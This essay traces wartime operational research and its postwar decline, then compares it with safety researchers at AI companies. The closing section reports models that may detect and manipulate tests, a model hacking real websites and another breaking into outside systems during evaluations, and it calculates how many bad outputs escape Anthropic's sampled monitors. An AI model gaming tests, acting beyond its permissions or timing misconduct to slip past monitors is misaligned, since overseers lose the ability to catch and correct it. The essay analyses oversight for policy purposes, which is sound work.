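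In April 1942 the government asked Mr Justice Singleton, who had settled the argument over German squadrons, for an independent judgement of what bombing Germany could achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. He reported on 20 May that bombing alone should not be expected to win the war, but that it might prove decisive if Germany failed in Russia. He could not decide how much the German raids had reduced British production or morale, so he had no baseline for predicting the effects of bombing Germany. The head of the Navy quoted the report in support of his case, and Portal answered that it proved nothing. Singleton's first inquiry had succeeded because he could use call-sign records to determine who was right. No comparable record existed of how bombing affected a country's will to fight, and he could not create one in five weeks without analysts of his own.

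## American operations analysis groups

The United States Navy had the kind of central research body that Singleton could have used. Its Operations Research Group worked for many commands at once, lending them scientists who later returned to the group. The Army Air Forces stayed closer to the British pattern and put analysts on the staffs of individual generals.

### Captain Baker's request

In the first half of 1942 U-boats sank more than 400 ships between Newfoundland and the Caribbean. Captain Wilder Baker, who headed the Atlantic Fleet's anti-submarine unit in Boston, had already visited Britain and met Blackett, according to HistoryNet. On 16 March he asked the Navy's coordinator of research for ten men, five to keep statistics and five to analyse them. He wanted the two groups kept separate so that the analysts could maintain the atmosphere of a research institution. Baker had found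 the British analyses very useful but was uneasy about relying on them when no American agency could check the data.

He copied two passages of Blackett's memorandum into his letter. In one, Blackett suggested choosing some staff, such as "gifted mathematicians, lawyers, chess players", purely for their analytic ability. Philip Morse, who agreed to lead the group, took this almost literally. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017), a history published by the research organisation that grew out of the group, lists actuaries, geologists and a chess champion among the members.

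Work began on 1 April 1942 with a contract between Columbia University and the government's wartime research office. The scientists worked for the Navy, but the university employed them, partly to give them some freedom from military pressure. Morse recalled that the officers never seemed to know "whether to ask us or order us to do things".

### Search theory and the first field posts

The officers showed the newcomers a room full of reports on actions against U-boats and expected them to read it all. The scientists asked for a week to work out a theory of search first. In its simplest form, for an aircraft searching an area at random, the theory gives

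P = 1 − e^(−S × v × t / A)

where P is the chance of finding a U-boat in an area of A square miles, v is the aircraft's speed, t is the hours it flies and S is the effective search width, as in Williams's formula.

The plan depends heavily on S. An aircraft flying at 120 miles an hour over 10,000 square miles needs about 29 hours for an even chance of success if S is 2 miles, and about 58 hours if S is 1 mile. The scientists' predicted number of sightings did not match the pilots' reports. "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports," Morse said, so he wanted to send civilians to the bases to measure how far crews could see. Baker resisted, then agreed, and five analysts had gone by July.

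By Boroughs's account, only 2 per cent of attacks on U-boats in the first half of 1942 sank one. One of the analysts' early recommendations was to explode depth charges at 25 feet instead of as deep as 75, and the Navy told crews not to attack a boat that had been under for more than 30 seconds. The success rate rose fivefold. Coastal Command's section had reached the same conclusions earlier, so the Americans were partly confirming British work. Here too, the new setting may not explain all of the improvement.

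The theory had a clearer success in Brazil. Jacinto Steinhardt, a chemist posted to the naval base at Recife, had to plan a watch for five German ships carrying rubber and tin through a gap 1,500 miles wide. The base could make four long-range flights a day. Using his search plans, the Navy sank four of the five.

### One office for many commands

In the summer of 1942 most of the group moved to Washington and joined the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, Commander in Chief of the United States Fleet. The group studied only anti-submarine warfare until late 1943, when the U-boat threat receded and it formed sections for American submarines, naval aircraft, anti-aircraft fire and landings. Each section dealt with one kind of fighting wherever it took place, whereas an RAF section dealt with whatever its command did.

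The group grew from seven scientists in the spring of 1942 to about 70 in August 1945, with an annual budget of roughly $800,000. More than half its effort went into field work in the first year and more than a third over the whole war. Analysts went on a submarine's war patrol and spent weeks with the carriers off Okinawa during the Japanese suicide attacks.

The submarine section had five analysts at Pearl Harbor, who reported to the Pacific submarine force's strategic planning officer and handled urgent problems, and six in Washington, who reported to the submarine desk in King's headquarters and handled longer ones. The two offices exchanged people every six months so that some of the Washington analysts always had recent experience of operations. For the same reason, the group chose somebody just back from a base to look after the interests of everyone still in the field.

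The group was proud of having resisted "fragmentation". Its leaders argued that a single organisation could move people as the war moved, send specialists where they were needed, and show senior officers what several fleets had learned. The RAF could not easily do any of this, and its section in Cairo had to wait for staff.

The group also exchanged information with Britain through its central office. From November 1942 it kept analysts in London, usually at least three, who gathered British reports and sent them to Washington. When prisoners and other sources revealed that the Germans had a torpedo that steered towards the noise of a ship, the group's analysts worked out how it probably operated and got a laboratory to build a copy of its controls. One of them went to England to compare the evidence. By the group's account, both countries were already producing a countermeasure when the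 torpedo came into full production, and the torpedo hit only one or two destroyers a month.

| | RAF home commands | US Navy group |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each section | One command | One kind of warfare |
| Employer | Ministry of Aircraft Production | Columbia University; from 1944 the government's wartime research office |
| Who ranked the work | The Commander-in-Chief | The head of King's Readiness Division for the central office; the borrowing fleet or division for the others |
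| Who released reports | The Commander-in-Chief | The same officers who ranked the work |
| Who could compare several commands' records | Nobody, as a regular job | The central office |

### The Eighth Air Force's section

The Eighth Air Force, which bombed Germany by day from bases in England, followed the example of RAF Bomber Command. In May 1942 one of General Ira Eaker's staff discussed an American section with Dickins, and that October two lawyers and four scientists arrived. According to the RAF's official history, they first joined Bomber Command's section to learn the work, and E. A. Lovell, one of Dickins's scientists, was assigned to help them. One of the lawyers, John M. Harlan, later a Supreme Court justice, led the group. Morse defended mixed teams in Physics Today in 1950 and mentioned that they had included even lawyers.

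When the American analysts arrived, the Eighth Air Force had no system for collecting data on visual bombing or judging its accuracy. Creating one was among their first jobs, according to *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Charles McArthur's history of the section. They used photographs taken during the attacks to work out where the bombs had fallen, so they could compare bomber groups.

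Late in 1942 Colonel Curtis LeMay tightened his group's formation to protect it from fighters. Each bombardier normally followed the leading aircraft for direction but judged the range himself, which the tight formation made impossible. LeMay proposed that everyone release when the leader did. The analysts had independently suspected that this would be more accurate. Many officers doubted it, so the analysts collected results from missions flown LeMay's way, and the evidence persuaded the Eighth to make the method standard.

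Suppose the average bombardier puts 15 per cent of his bombs in a given circle and the best puts 30 per cent. If the whole formation uses the best man's aim, the expected share doubles, but one mistake by him spoils the whole attack. Ten missions by 18 aircraft provide up to 180 separate tests when each bombardier aims for himself, but only ten when they all follow a leader. An officer who judged the method on a couple of missions would have learned almost nothing, so it mattered that somebody was measuring every attack.

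According to *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis*, less than 15 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in October 1942, and more than 60 per cent did two years later. The Eighth could then put the same weight of bombs within that distance with about a quarter of the earlier load. The new method of release was only one reason for the improvement, since crews and tactics also changed a good deal in those two years. The later figure also probably covers only bombing in clear weather. On many missions cloud forced the Eighth to bomb by radar, with poor accuracy.

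The analyst G. B. Price arranged for two combat aircraft and their crews to make simulated attacks on two targets in Oxford, to find out how much of the error in H2X radar bombing was the fault of the equipment. *The Oxford Experiment in H2X Radar Bombing* describes the attacks. No one was shooting at the crews, so the remaining errors came from the radar and the people using it.

The section also recruited a newspaperman, Porter Henry, to edit a monthly magazine called *Short Bursts*, which used comics and slogans to pass on what the analysts had learned about gunnery and German fighter tactics. Blackett had wanted this kind of work, which Larnder had restricted.

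Like Dickins, Harlan's people served one headquarters. The leader study took no great courage, because it supported an ambitious colonel who wanted the numbers. In both air forces, the analysts who measured bombing accuracy were not the ones asked which targets to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Question of What to Target* notes that General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, set up a separate Committee of Operations Analysts in Washington at about the same time, and American advice on targets came from there.

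### Morse and Kimball on the officer's part

Just after the war, Morse and his colleague George Kimball described the Navy group's methods in a classified book, which was released to the public in 1951 as *Methods of Operations Research*. They described the analyst's product as a quantitative basis for a decision. Adding factors that could not be put into numbers, such as morale and politics, was in their words the officer's "prerogative and responsibility".

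The analyst supplies only one part of the decision. An officer may overrule the figures, but if he follows them he cannot blame the analyst for what they left out. This rule also avoids the problem with Blackett's preference for silence, because the analyst can report a failure before he has a remedy.

Morse looked for improvements "by factors of 3 or 10 or more". This suited the poor quality of combat data. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed, a hundred attacks will sink two U-boats on average, but chance will produce three or more sinkings about one time in three. A change that raised the success rate by half would therefore be indistinguishable from luck. Ten sinkings, five times the average, would occur by luck less than once in ten thousand times.

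He also insisted that analysts should not take credit for victories, because officers had made the decisions. Smeed gave his juniors at Bomber Command much the same advice. It was probably easier to follow in the Navy, since the central office knew who had done the work even if the fleet did not.

### Candour under a home office

A commander at a distant base could send an analyst away, but he could not fire him or keep the analyst's results from the central office. That office received about 1,600 reports in an average month, and by the summer of 1945 it had put nearly all the Navy's important operational data on punched cards. If Bomber Command had used the same arrangement, Smeed might have moved to a central post within a year and taken the case against gun turrets with him.

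The analysts did report faults. They found that the Mark 18 torpedo did poorly because it was slow, and that both it and the older Mark 14 were passing underneath ships of shallow draught. They also corrected submariners. In 1944 many captains switched off their radar because they believed Japanese aircraft were homing in on it. The analysts compared the number of aircraft met each day with the radar on and off, allowed for the radar's longer reach, and found no difference. But neither finding criticised the submarine command's own plans, and the analysts were free to criticise torpedoes because, as Blackett had intended, they worked for the people who fired them.

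The home office gave analysts less protection when their reports were to be distributed. In July 1943 King put the group under the Tenth Fleet, his anti-submarine organisation, partly to stop it from sending out information that the Tenth Fleet had not checked. Under the rules of October 1944, a fleet or division that borrowed analysts controlled the distribution of their reports. The analysts had a right to consult the group's director only on the scientific side of their problems. Larnder's scientists were in a similar position.

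The central office was inside King's headquarters. It could protect an analyst from an admiral in Trinidad, but if King was at fault, the director was in much the same position as Dickins. A central safety team that lends researchers to an AI company's product groups has the same weakness. It can protect a researcher from the head of a product, but its own head still answers to the chief executive.

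The case for the Navy's arrangement rests mostly on its design, because no wartime episode tested it as severely as Berlin tested Bomber Command's. The Navy arrangement's clearest advocate was Steinhardt, who took over after the war. A later colleague told Boroughs that Steinhardt expected an analyst to be "the one person who can stand up to leadership".

### The cost in closeness

Boroughs writes that Morse sent analysts only to commands that asked for them, and for six months at most. But two analysts in turn held the post in Morocco from May 1943 to September 1944, so one of them must have stayed for about eight months or longer. Still, no analyst in the field was likely to match Dickins's three years with Harris, and a commander who wanted to know what his predecessors had tried had to ask Washington.

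Waiting for a request also delayed the analysts' help. The Pacific Fleet's air command didn't ask for analysts until early 1945, and the first two went out in February, more than three months after the suicide attacks began. Distance also hampered the section that studied landings. It worked in Washington from operation reports that lacked the facts it needed, and it had to estimate the accuracy of naval guns from target practice.

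Ellis Johnson, a geophysicist, went to the other extreme, giving up both his civilian status and Blackett's rule against executive authority. Early in 1942 he led a separate group at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory that studied how to use mines against Japan. The group later joined the Navy Department's staff, where it had little influence on the large decisions. By then Johnson had left for the Pacific in uniform. He said the Navy had invited him to join because he was too much of a thorn in its side as a civilian. In 1945 he was director of mining for LeMay, who now commanded the B-29 bombers attacking Japan. Johnson proposed that the bombers fly singly, at night and below 5,000 feet to lay the mines. Between March and August they dropped about 12,000 mines and lost 15 aircraft. Japan lost some 600 merchant ships to the mines.

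## What happened to embedded analysts after the war

When the war ended, Harris, Slessor and other British air commanders recommended keeping their scientists. According to the RAF's official history, nobody considered closing the sections, though they shrank along with the air force. The Air Ministry and the Ministry of Aircraft Production drew up a long list of peacetime duties for them, including analysing exercises and lecturing staff officers on their methods.

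Recruiting scientists was harder. The planners knew that secrecy and the lack of original research, which scientists had tolerated during the war, would deter the best of them in peacetime. They hoped scientists would move between universities and the services, and wanted a reserve of former analysts whom the RAF could recall if another war broke out. Moving between the two proved largely impractical, partly because techniques and equipment kept getting more complex. For some years the leading practitioners were still those who had learned the work during the war.

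The failure of the exchange probably affected analysts' independence as well as their numbers. Blackett had a university post to go back to, but a scientist who made a career in an RAF section after 1945 was in a position closer to Dickins's.

### Steel, coal and the first societies

Outside the forces, operational research spread first to Britain's large industries. David Edgerton told The Santiago Boys that Sir Charles Goodeve, a chemist who had worked on naval weapons during the war, took it into the steel industry, and that the nationalised coal mines also employed operational researchers. Like an RAF command, these industries had many similar units, a headquarters and plenty of records that few people had analysed.

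British scientists founded an Operational Research Club, whose *Operational Research Quarterly* began in 1950 with Blackett's article. In the National Research Council's *Operations Research* (1951), a committee of American scientists that included Philip Morse, Steinhardt, Ellis Johnson and Goodeve tried to explain the subject to executives. Their examples included a British study of how to lay road surfaces, which saved about £1 million a year, and an astronomer's study of whether a department store's newspaper advertisements increased its profits. The Operations Research Society of America was founded in 1952, with Morse as its first president.

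The committee kept most of Blackett's terms. It wanted the analysts "built in at the top" of a firm, with unimpeded access to information and direct contact with the people who made decisions. The analysts were to examine any relevant question, and the executive would decide what to do. The committee warned that the work would cease to be operations research if a firm gave it a minor place in the organisation. But it offered no rule about who else could read a report, or what an analyst should do if the executive disliked it.

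### How the terms wore away

Blackett insisted in 1950 that analysts should choose their own problems. Coastal Command's section had that freedom, since it could report on a subject without being asked. Whether analysts still had it after the war is a good test of what happened to the profession.

*Operational Research as a Science*, an American journal article of the early 1950s, starts instead with a busy executive who has decisions to make. He hears about the scientific method, finds it a heavy and intricate tool, and employs scientists to use it for him. By 1971 the American society had published guidelines for its profession, which GAO, the audit agency of the United States Congress, reprinted in a report on computer simulation. The table compares these guidelines with the committee's terms of twenty years earlier.

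| | National Research Council, 1951 | American society, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unimpeded | All the information that the analyst can reasonably be thought to need for the problem |
| Choice of problem | Any relevant question | A problem that the organisation poses, which the analyst then defines in close cooperation with the client |
| Place | At the top, in contact with those who decide | In contact with whichever part of the organisation sponsors the study |
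| Readers of the report | No rule | The sponsor only, unless the sponsor directs otherwise |

Under the 1971 guidelines, analysts were also supposed to keep the public interest in mind and state what a study had left out. The guidelines had to suit outside consultants as well as employees, which explains some of the narrowing. But a consultant working one study at a time can rarely raise a question that nobody has paid for. Coastal Command's staff were sure of their crews' aim, so they would have been unlikely to hire anyone to check it.

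Academic journals gave analysts a way to make a career without pleasing a client, but they favoured mathematics. A firm will not usually let an analyst publish its failures, but a new algorithm reveals nothing about the firm. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters to the American society's journal, the editor, Hugh Miser, noted that the 1971 volume ran to 1,685 pages, 409 more than any before it. Safety researchers at AI companies will feel a similar pull if they can publish a new test for models but not its results on their own company's models.

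Raw records also became harder to get, and in peacetime the ones military analysts most needed, from combat, did not exist. In a letter in the same collection, Morse wrote that designers' wartime estimates of how well a weapon would work were usually about three times too high, and that his own group's predictions could be wrong by a factor of ten until it had data from battle. In 1949 he helped to assess the B-36 bomber for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff using only the designers' figures and intelligence estimates that changed from month to month. Enough of his colleagues remembered the war to agree on how much to reduce the figures. He thought that many later analysts used such figures without reducing them.

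### Ackoff's criticism

In *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), Russell Ackoff, a University of Pennsylvania professor who had helped establish operational research in America, attacked what the field had become. He blamed academic operational research for dispersing analysts within their organisations, displacing them from their work and breaking up the mixture of disciplines. That mixture had been a strength of the wartime sections, which C. Gordon, the geneticist behind Coastal Command's maintenance schedules, had praised for their "complete disregard for frontiers between the different subjects".

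Extracts on the blog McGee's Musings (2003) contain Ackoff's main argument. He wrote that for about twenty years analysts had fitted their work to the situations they faced, but now they took on situations that suited the techniques they knew. He called their students "text-book products" and said their meetings and journals were full of abstractions from an imagined reality. He also objected to the field's search for the single best solution and to its pursuit of objectivity, although officers had valued civilian scientists for their impartiality.

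Ackoff said that American operations research was dead but not yet buried (quoted in Niiniluoto 1984, *Paradigms and problem-solving in operations research*). In a second 1979 paper, he suggested that a different approach might revive it.

The replies conceded much of Ackoff's criticism. *The Last Mohicans of OR* called his paper one of the most serious and merciless challenges the field had received, and described an identity crisis deeper than the current quarrel over queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Another American article of 1979, *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, warned that the field might be absorbed into others if it kept concentrating on short-term problems and mathematical technique. But the criticism changed little in the United States, according to Ackoff's obituary by INFORMS (2009). He wrote in 1987 that he had not abandoned the field but that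 "it abandoned me", and he stayed away from the American societies' meetings for at least twenty years.

Ackoff's argument is more convincing about universities than about working analysts. Someone who spent a month improving a factory's schedule had little reason to write a paper about it, so the journals probably made the profession look more detached from practice than it was. *Operational research and ethics*, a literature review by Ormerod and Ulrich, cites writers of the 1980s who criticised the practice itself. They complained that only rich and powerful organisations could afford operational research, and that it had come to support whatever managers were already doing. That complaint follows from letting the client choose the question.

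### The anti-missile inquiry

In August 1969 President Nixon won the critical Senate vote on funding Safeguard by 51 to 50. The system was meant to protect the silos of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles by shooting down Soviet warheads, and scientists had testified for and against it. That November Albert Wohlstetter, a leading supporter of the system and a member of the Operations Research Society of America, asked the society to examine the professional conduct of the scientists who had opposed it. The society's council appointed a committee, accepted its report in May 1971 and published it that September with the new guidelines.

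The committee concentrated on whether Minuteman was in danger and did not judge whether the country should build Safeguard. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) describes the most dramatic dispute, over what share of the missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter estimated 5 per cent, while George Rathjens, an opponent of Safeguard at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated 25 per cent. The committee found small errors and biased assumptions in Rathjens's work, criticised him rather severely and praised Wohlstetter for calculating correctly.

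Most of such a gap can come from assumptions that nobody could check. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 500 missiles with three warheads each at 1,000 silos, one missile in five fails, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its silo. If the attackers can instantly retarget other missiles to make up for the failures, every silo is hit at least once and about 4 per cent survive. If they cannot, half the silos have two warheads aimed at them, from different missiles, and half have one. Each warhead then has a 76 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.95), and the share that survives is

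0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.24² ≈ 0.15

So one assumption about Soviet engineering nearly quadruples the number of survivors.

Wohlstetter assumed that the attackers could retarget. Rathjens knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a technique, but the committee accepted the assumption because Wohlstetter had not claimed that the Soviets had one. The committee was stricter with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who doubted that the Soviet Union could use missiles from submarines to pin Minuteman in its silos while it destroyed American bombers. The committee wrote that the opponents could make that argument only if they considered all reasonable tactics and showed that none would work. Doty saw a double standard. Even R. Stanley La Vallee, who wrote to the journal in support of the inquiry, thought this requirement too stringent and one-sided.

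Critics also objected to the procedure. None of the six people the committee faulted was a member of the society, and by Doty's account none considered himself an operational researcher. The physicist Richard Garwin compared the inquiry to a court without rules, limits on its jurisdiction or safeguards for the accused. Saul Gass, a member since 1954, complained that the society had written the rules after the game was over. Five council members had opposed publication. Morse dissociated himself from the report, arguing that the dispute was about how to judge unverifiable assumptions and that this was no reason to call an opponent unscientific.

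Miser replied that the society's charter required it to maintain professional standards. The society had invited Rathjens and two MIT colleagues to take part within a week of Wohlstetter's complaint, and later offered to print their comments on the draft, but they refused both times. But Panofsky heard nothing until he received the report. Miser also wrote that nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong. That may have been true of the details, but it did not answer the charge that the committee had examined mainly the issues on which Wohlstetter's side was strongest. The opponents mainly argued that Safeguard would not work well enough to be worth building.

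Senator Henry Jackson, Safeguard's strongest supporter in Congress, put the report in the Congressional Record, and the White House congratulated the society. Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions well, all but one of Safeguard's supporters liked the report, and all of Safeguard's opponents criticised it. He expected such inquiries to make scientists less willing to give public advice. He suggested that congressional committees instead retain small, balanced panels of scientists who would stay out of the public debate and question the witnesses themselves.

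The guidelines would not have helped an analyst whose own client was wrong. They acknowledged that anyone who wanted to disagree publicly with a client was in "a difficult ethical position", but the society had investigated outside critics of a government programme.

### The Navy's analysts today

The United States Navy's wartime group is now the Center for Naval Analyses, part of CNA, a nonprofit organisation with nearly 700 staff, according to a news release by CNA (2024). The centre is a federally funded research and development centre. The government pays for it but does not run it directly, so its analysts are not Navy employees.

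CNA keeps dozens of analysts with Navy and Marine Corps commands, including carrier strike groups, usually for two to three years. That is much longer than the six months Morse allowed, and it gives them time to learn how a staff works. They work beside the people who run operations, and CNA can send more of them in a crisis. Others work in headquarters offices, where, according to CNA's *Scientific Analysts*, they regularly attend staff meetings, answer questions at short notice and tell CNA what the Navy's leaders are starting to worry about. One who worked for the Chief of Naval Personnel has described for CNA how an officer stopped by to ask whether help with tuition fees kept sailors in the Navy, and how the officer had two studies on his desk by the end of the day.

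Field analysts therefore have the daily contact that Blackett wanted, but their employer is outside the chain of command, so the commander they advise does not control their careers. They have less protection from the Navy as a whole, because it is the centre's main customer. A U.S. Navy budget document for 2020 describes the centre's work for the Marine Corps, which cost about $6.4 million that year, as independent and objective, but it also places that work under the Marine Corps' own system for managing studies.

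The line between advising and deciding has moved a little. CNA describes the career of an analyst named Tallis, who drafted the fighting instructions of the United States Sixth Fleet. During the war, two RAF scientists had already helped rewrite the instructions for hunting U-boats in the Indian Ocean. In both cases the officers remained responsible for the orders.

Field analysts have also kept some of the freedom to find their own problems. CNA makes them responsible for identifying questions to study after a conflict and for collecting the data while they are there. Tallis sailed to the Arctic with a carrier strike group in 2018 as its commander's analyst, and afterwards wrote a study of carrier operations there that CNA says is still a central reference.

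## What safety researchers in AI companies can see, and whom they report to

The analysts CNA sends out with a carrier strike group are not employed by the Navy, but most safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, work for the company whose models they study. Their position is otherwise much like that of Blackett's scientists. They sit beside the people whose work they assess, and they depend on material that the company considers too sensitive to share outside, such as unreleased models and logs of what those models have done.

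The comparison is weaker on motive. A commander usually wanted his failures found. Williams's figures on wasted attacks, for example, helped Coastal Command do its job of sinking U-boats. A finding about a model's dangers may cost a company sales or let a competitor get ahead. The contrast isn't complete, since nobody at Bomber Command asked the scientists what it would take to destroy Berlin, and a company can also lose by missing a fault. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test of its hacking ability.

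Safety researchers also have nothing like a monthly count of sunk U-boats. The worst events they are trying to prevent have not happened, and that is only weak evidence of safety. A company with a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe each year would get through three years without one 94 per cent of the time. A company with a tenth of that risk would do so 99.4 per cent of the time, so three years without a catastrophe hardly help to tell the two apart. Researchers have to reason from smaller incidents and from tests, and their conclusions are hard to check. One such conclusion is Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions, which it raised from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

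Unlike a depth charge, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledges that the company's models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Records of ordinary use therefore matter more to safety researchers than they did to the wartime scientists, who already relied on them heavily.

### Tests and ordinary use

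Blackett wanted scientists to treat the first months of a new weapon's use as a continuation of its trials. OpenAI learned a similar lesson in the summer of 2026, when it let some of its staff use a model trained to work on one task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. A researcher who had seen only the original test results would not have known about these failures.

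OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats internal use as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring before public release. Early access for safety researchers therefore has to begin when a company's own staff start using a model. Some models are never released. Anthropic disclosed in August that it planned to keep a model it called Model 2, somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time, for internal use only.

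Anthropic has also disclosed how it watches its own staff's use of Claude. Other Claude models read a sample of the traffic, including some of the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The personal blog rud.is (2026) reproduces the sampling rates from the August report. The last column of the table is a calculation from those rates. If the monitors read a share s of the outputs, chosen at random, the chance that they read at least one of k bad outputs is

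1 − (1 − s)^k

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Bad outputs needed for an even chance that it reads one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by models in common agent software | The output | All | 1 |
| Reasoning where the model also used tools | The output | 5% | 14 |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | The request and the output | 25% | 3 |
| Other traffic where the model used tools | The request and the output | 0.2% | 347 |
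| Everything else | The request and the output | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 3,500 |

Agent software lets a model carry out many-step tasks on its own. A monitor checks about half of the text this software handles, including both requests and outputs. A second filter removes false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week by hand. The sampling is sensibly heaviest where a model can do the most damage. But the monitors do not cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to switch them off. Anthropic describes those weaknesses only in the unredacted version of the report.

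Incidents in the same report show why access to these logs matters more than access to test scores. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that it hacked real websites in three of them. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back over its records. A reviewer who opened a thousand of those runs at random would have had a 2 per cent chance of seeing one of the hacks. But every run had the unintended connection, so a reviewer who checked for it could have found it in the first one. Similarly, the Admiralty's figures on convoy losses had been available for two years before anybody compared them.

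In the other incident, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million. A researcher who only tested the filters could have found them excellent without learning that a large part of the traffic bypassed them.

### Training records

Logs are hard to interpret without knowing how the company trained the model. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning text to grading pressure, and that it had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, and a researcher who didn't know about the training would trust it too much. The American analysts made a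 similar mistake when they measured how well U-boats found convoys without knowing that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher.

Somebody at Anthropic could evidently see enough of the training records to write this down. When its models can do the work of its own researchers, the company also intends to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.

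What researchers can learn also depends on which version of a model they can test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. An outsider who could test only Fable would learn how well its safeguards worked but little about what the model could do without them.

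### What the companies do not disclose

Until July 2026, Anthropic was to give all staff with regular clearance the unredacted text of each finished Risk Report. Now it promises that text to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version, saying that some information is so sensitive that only part of a growing company should have it. For an earlier report, on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic showed the redacted passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical staff more broadly, and asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

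Two hundred readers is a large number by wartime standards. But a Risk Report is a finished product, like the Admiralty's estimate of how many U-boats were at sea. The policy doesn't specify which employees are among the 200, or give safety researchers a right to see the logs and training data behind the report. It sets no minimum time for testing a model before release and no minimum share of the company's computing for safety work. It requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy, to ensure that resources are sufficient, and lets that person decide what is sufficient.

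Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for spotting severe risks as its models become more capable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the framework's new section on governance thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and eWeek reports that the company is rewriting it. Employees at any of the three companies may well see more than the published rules entitle them to see. Dickins's section saw a great deal that no document entitled it to see, but such access depends on the goodwill of the people who grant it.

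### What outside evaluators could see

Anthropic has let outsiders check its reasoning about risk since 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. The company published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

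METR then reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

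METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also asked for a bigger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence. One miscounted answer in 16 would rarely change the conclusion. The small sample matters more, because even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random sample of the staff, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR presumably found the miscount because it could see more than the published summary. Bomber Command's claims had similarly gone uncorrected until Butt compared them with the photographs.

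METR also drew on public evidence, including its measurements of earlier models and its impressions of Opus 4.6 in public use. Nobody outside Anthropic can form such impressions of Model 2. As companies keep stronger models for themselves, outside evaluators depend more on what the companies choose to show them.

Anthropic's policy is to give outside reviewers a Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They also get some answers to questions, but not the logs. Anthropic may divide the report among several reviewers, and then no single outsider would see all of it. The RAF's sections had the same problem when each could see only its own command's figures.

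Outside review is also mostly optional. Anthropic must arrange it only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board and has no financial stake in it, can ask for a review at other times. According to thezvi, the Trust had not done so for the August report.

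OpenAI has tried something closer to Blackett's arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The protocols provide for a secure place to work on site, talks with employees, a way to settle disputes and cooling-off periods for assessors with possible conflicts of interest. The talks with employees may be the most useful of these, because an engineer can mention a problem that no log was set up to record. Much will depend on whether the assessors can pursue such a problem outside their original scope, as Coastal Command's scientists could but the consultants companies hired after the war usually could not.

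### Whom the researchers answer to

Blackett kept his sections apart from the ministry that made the equipment, so that no scientist would have to tell his employer that its radar did not work. AI companies lack this separation, because the same organisation builds, uses and sells the model. The chief executive is in effect both the commander who uses the equipment and the minister responsible for making it.

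In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety staff under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

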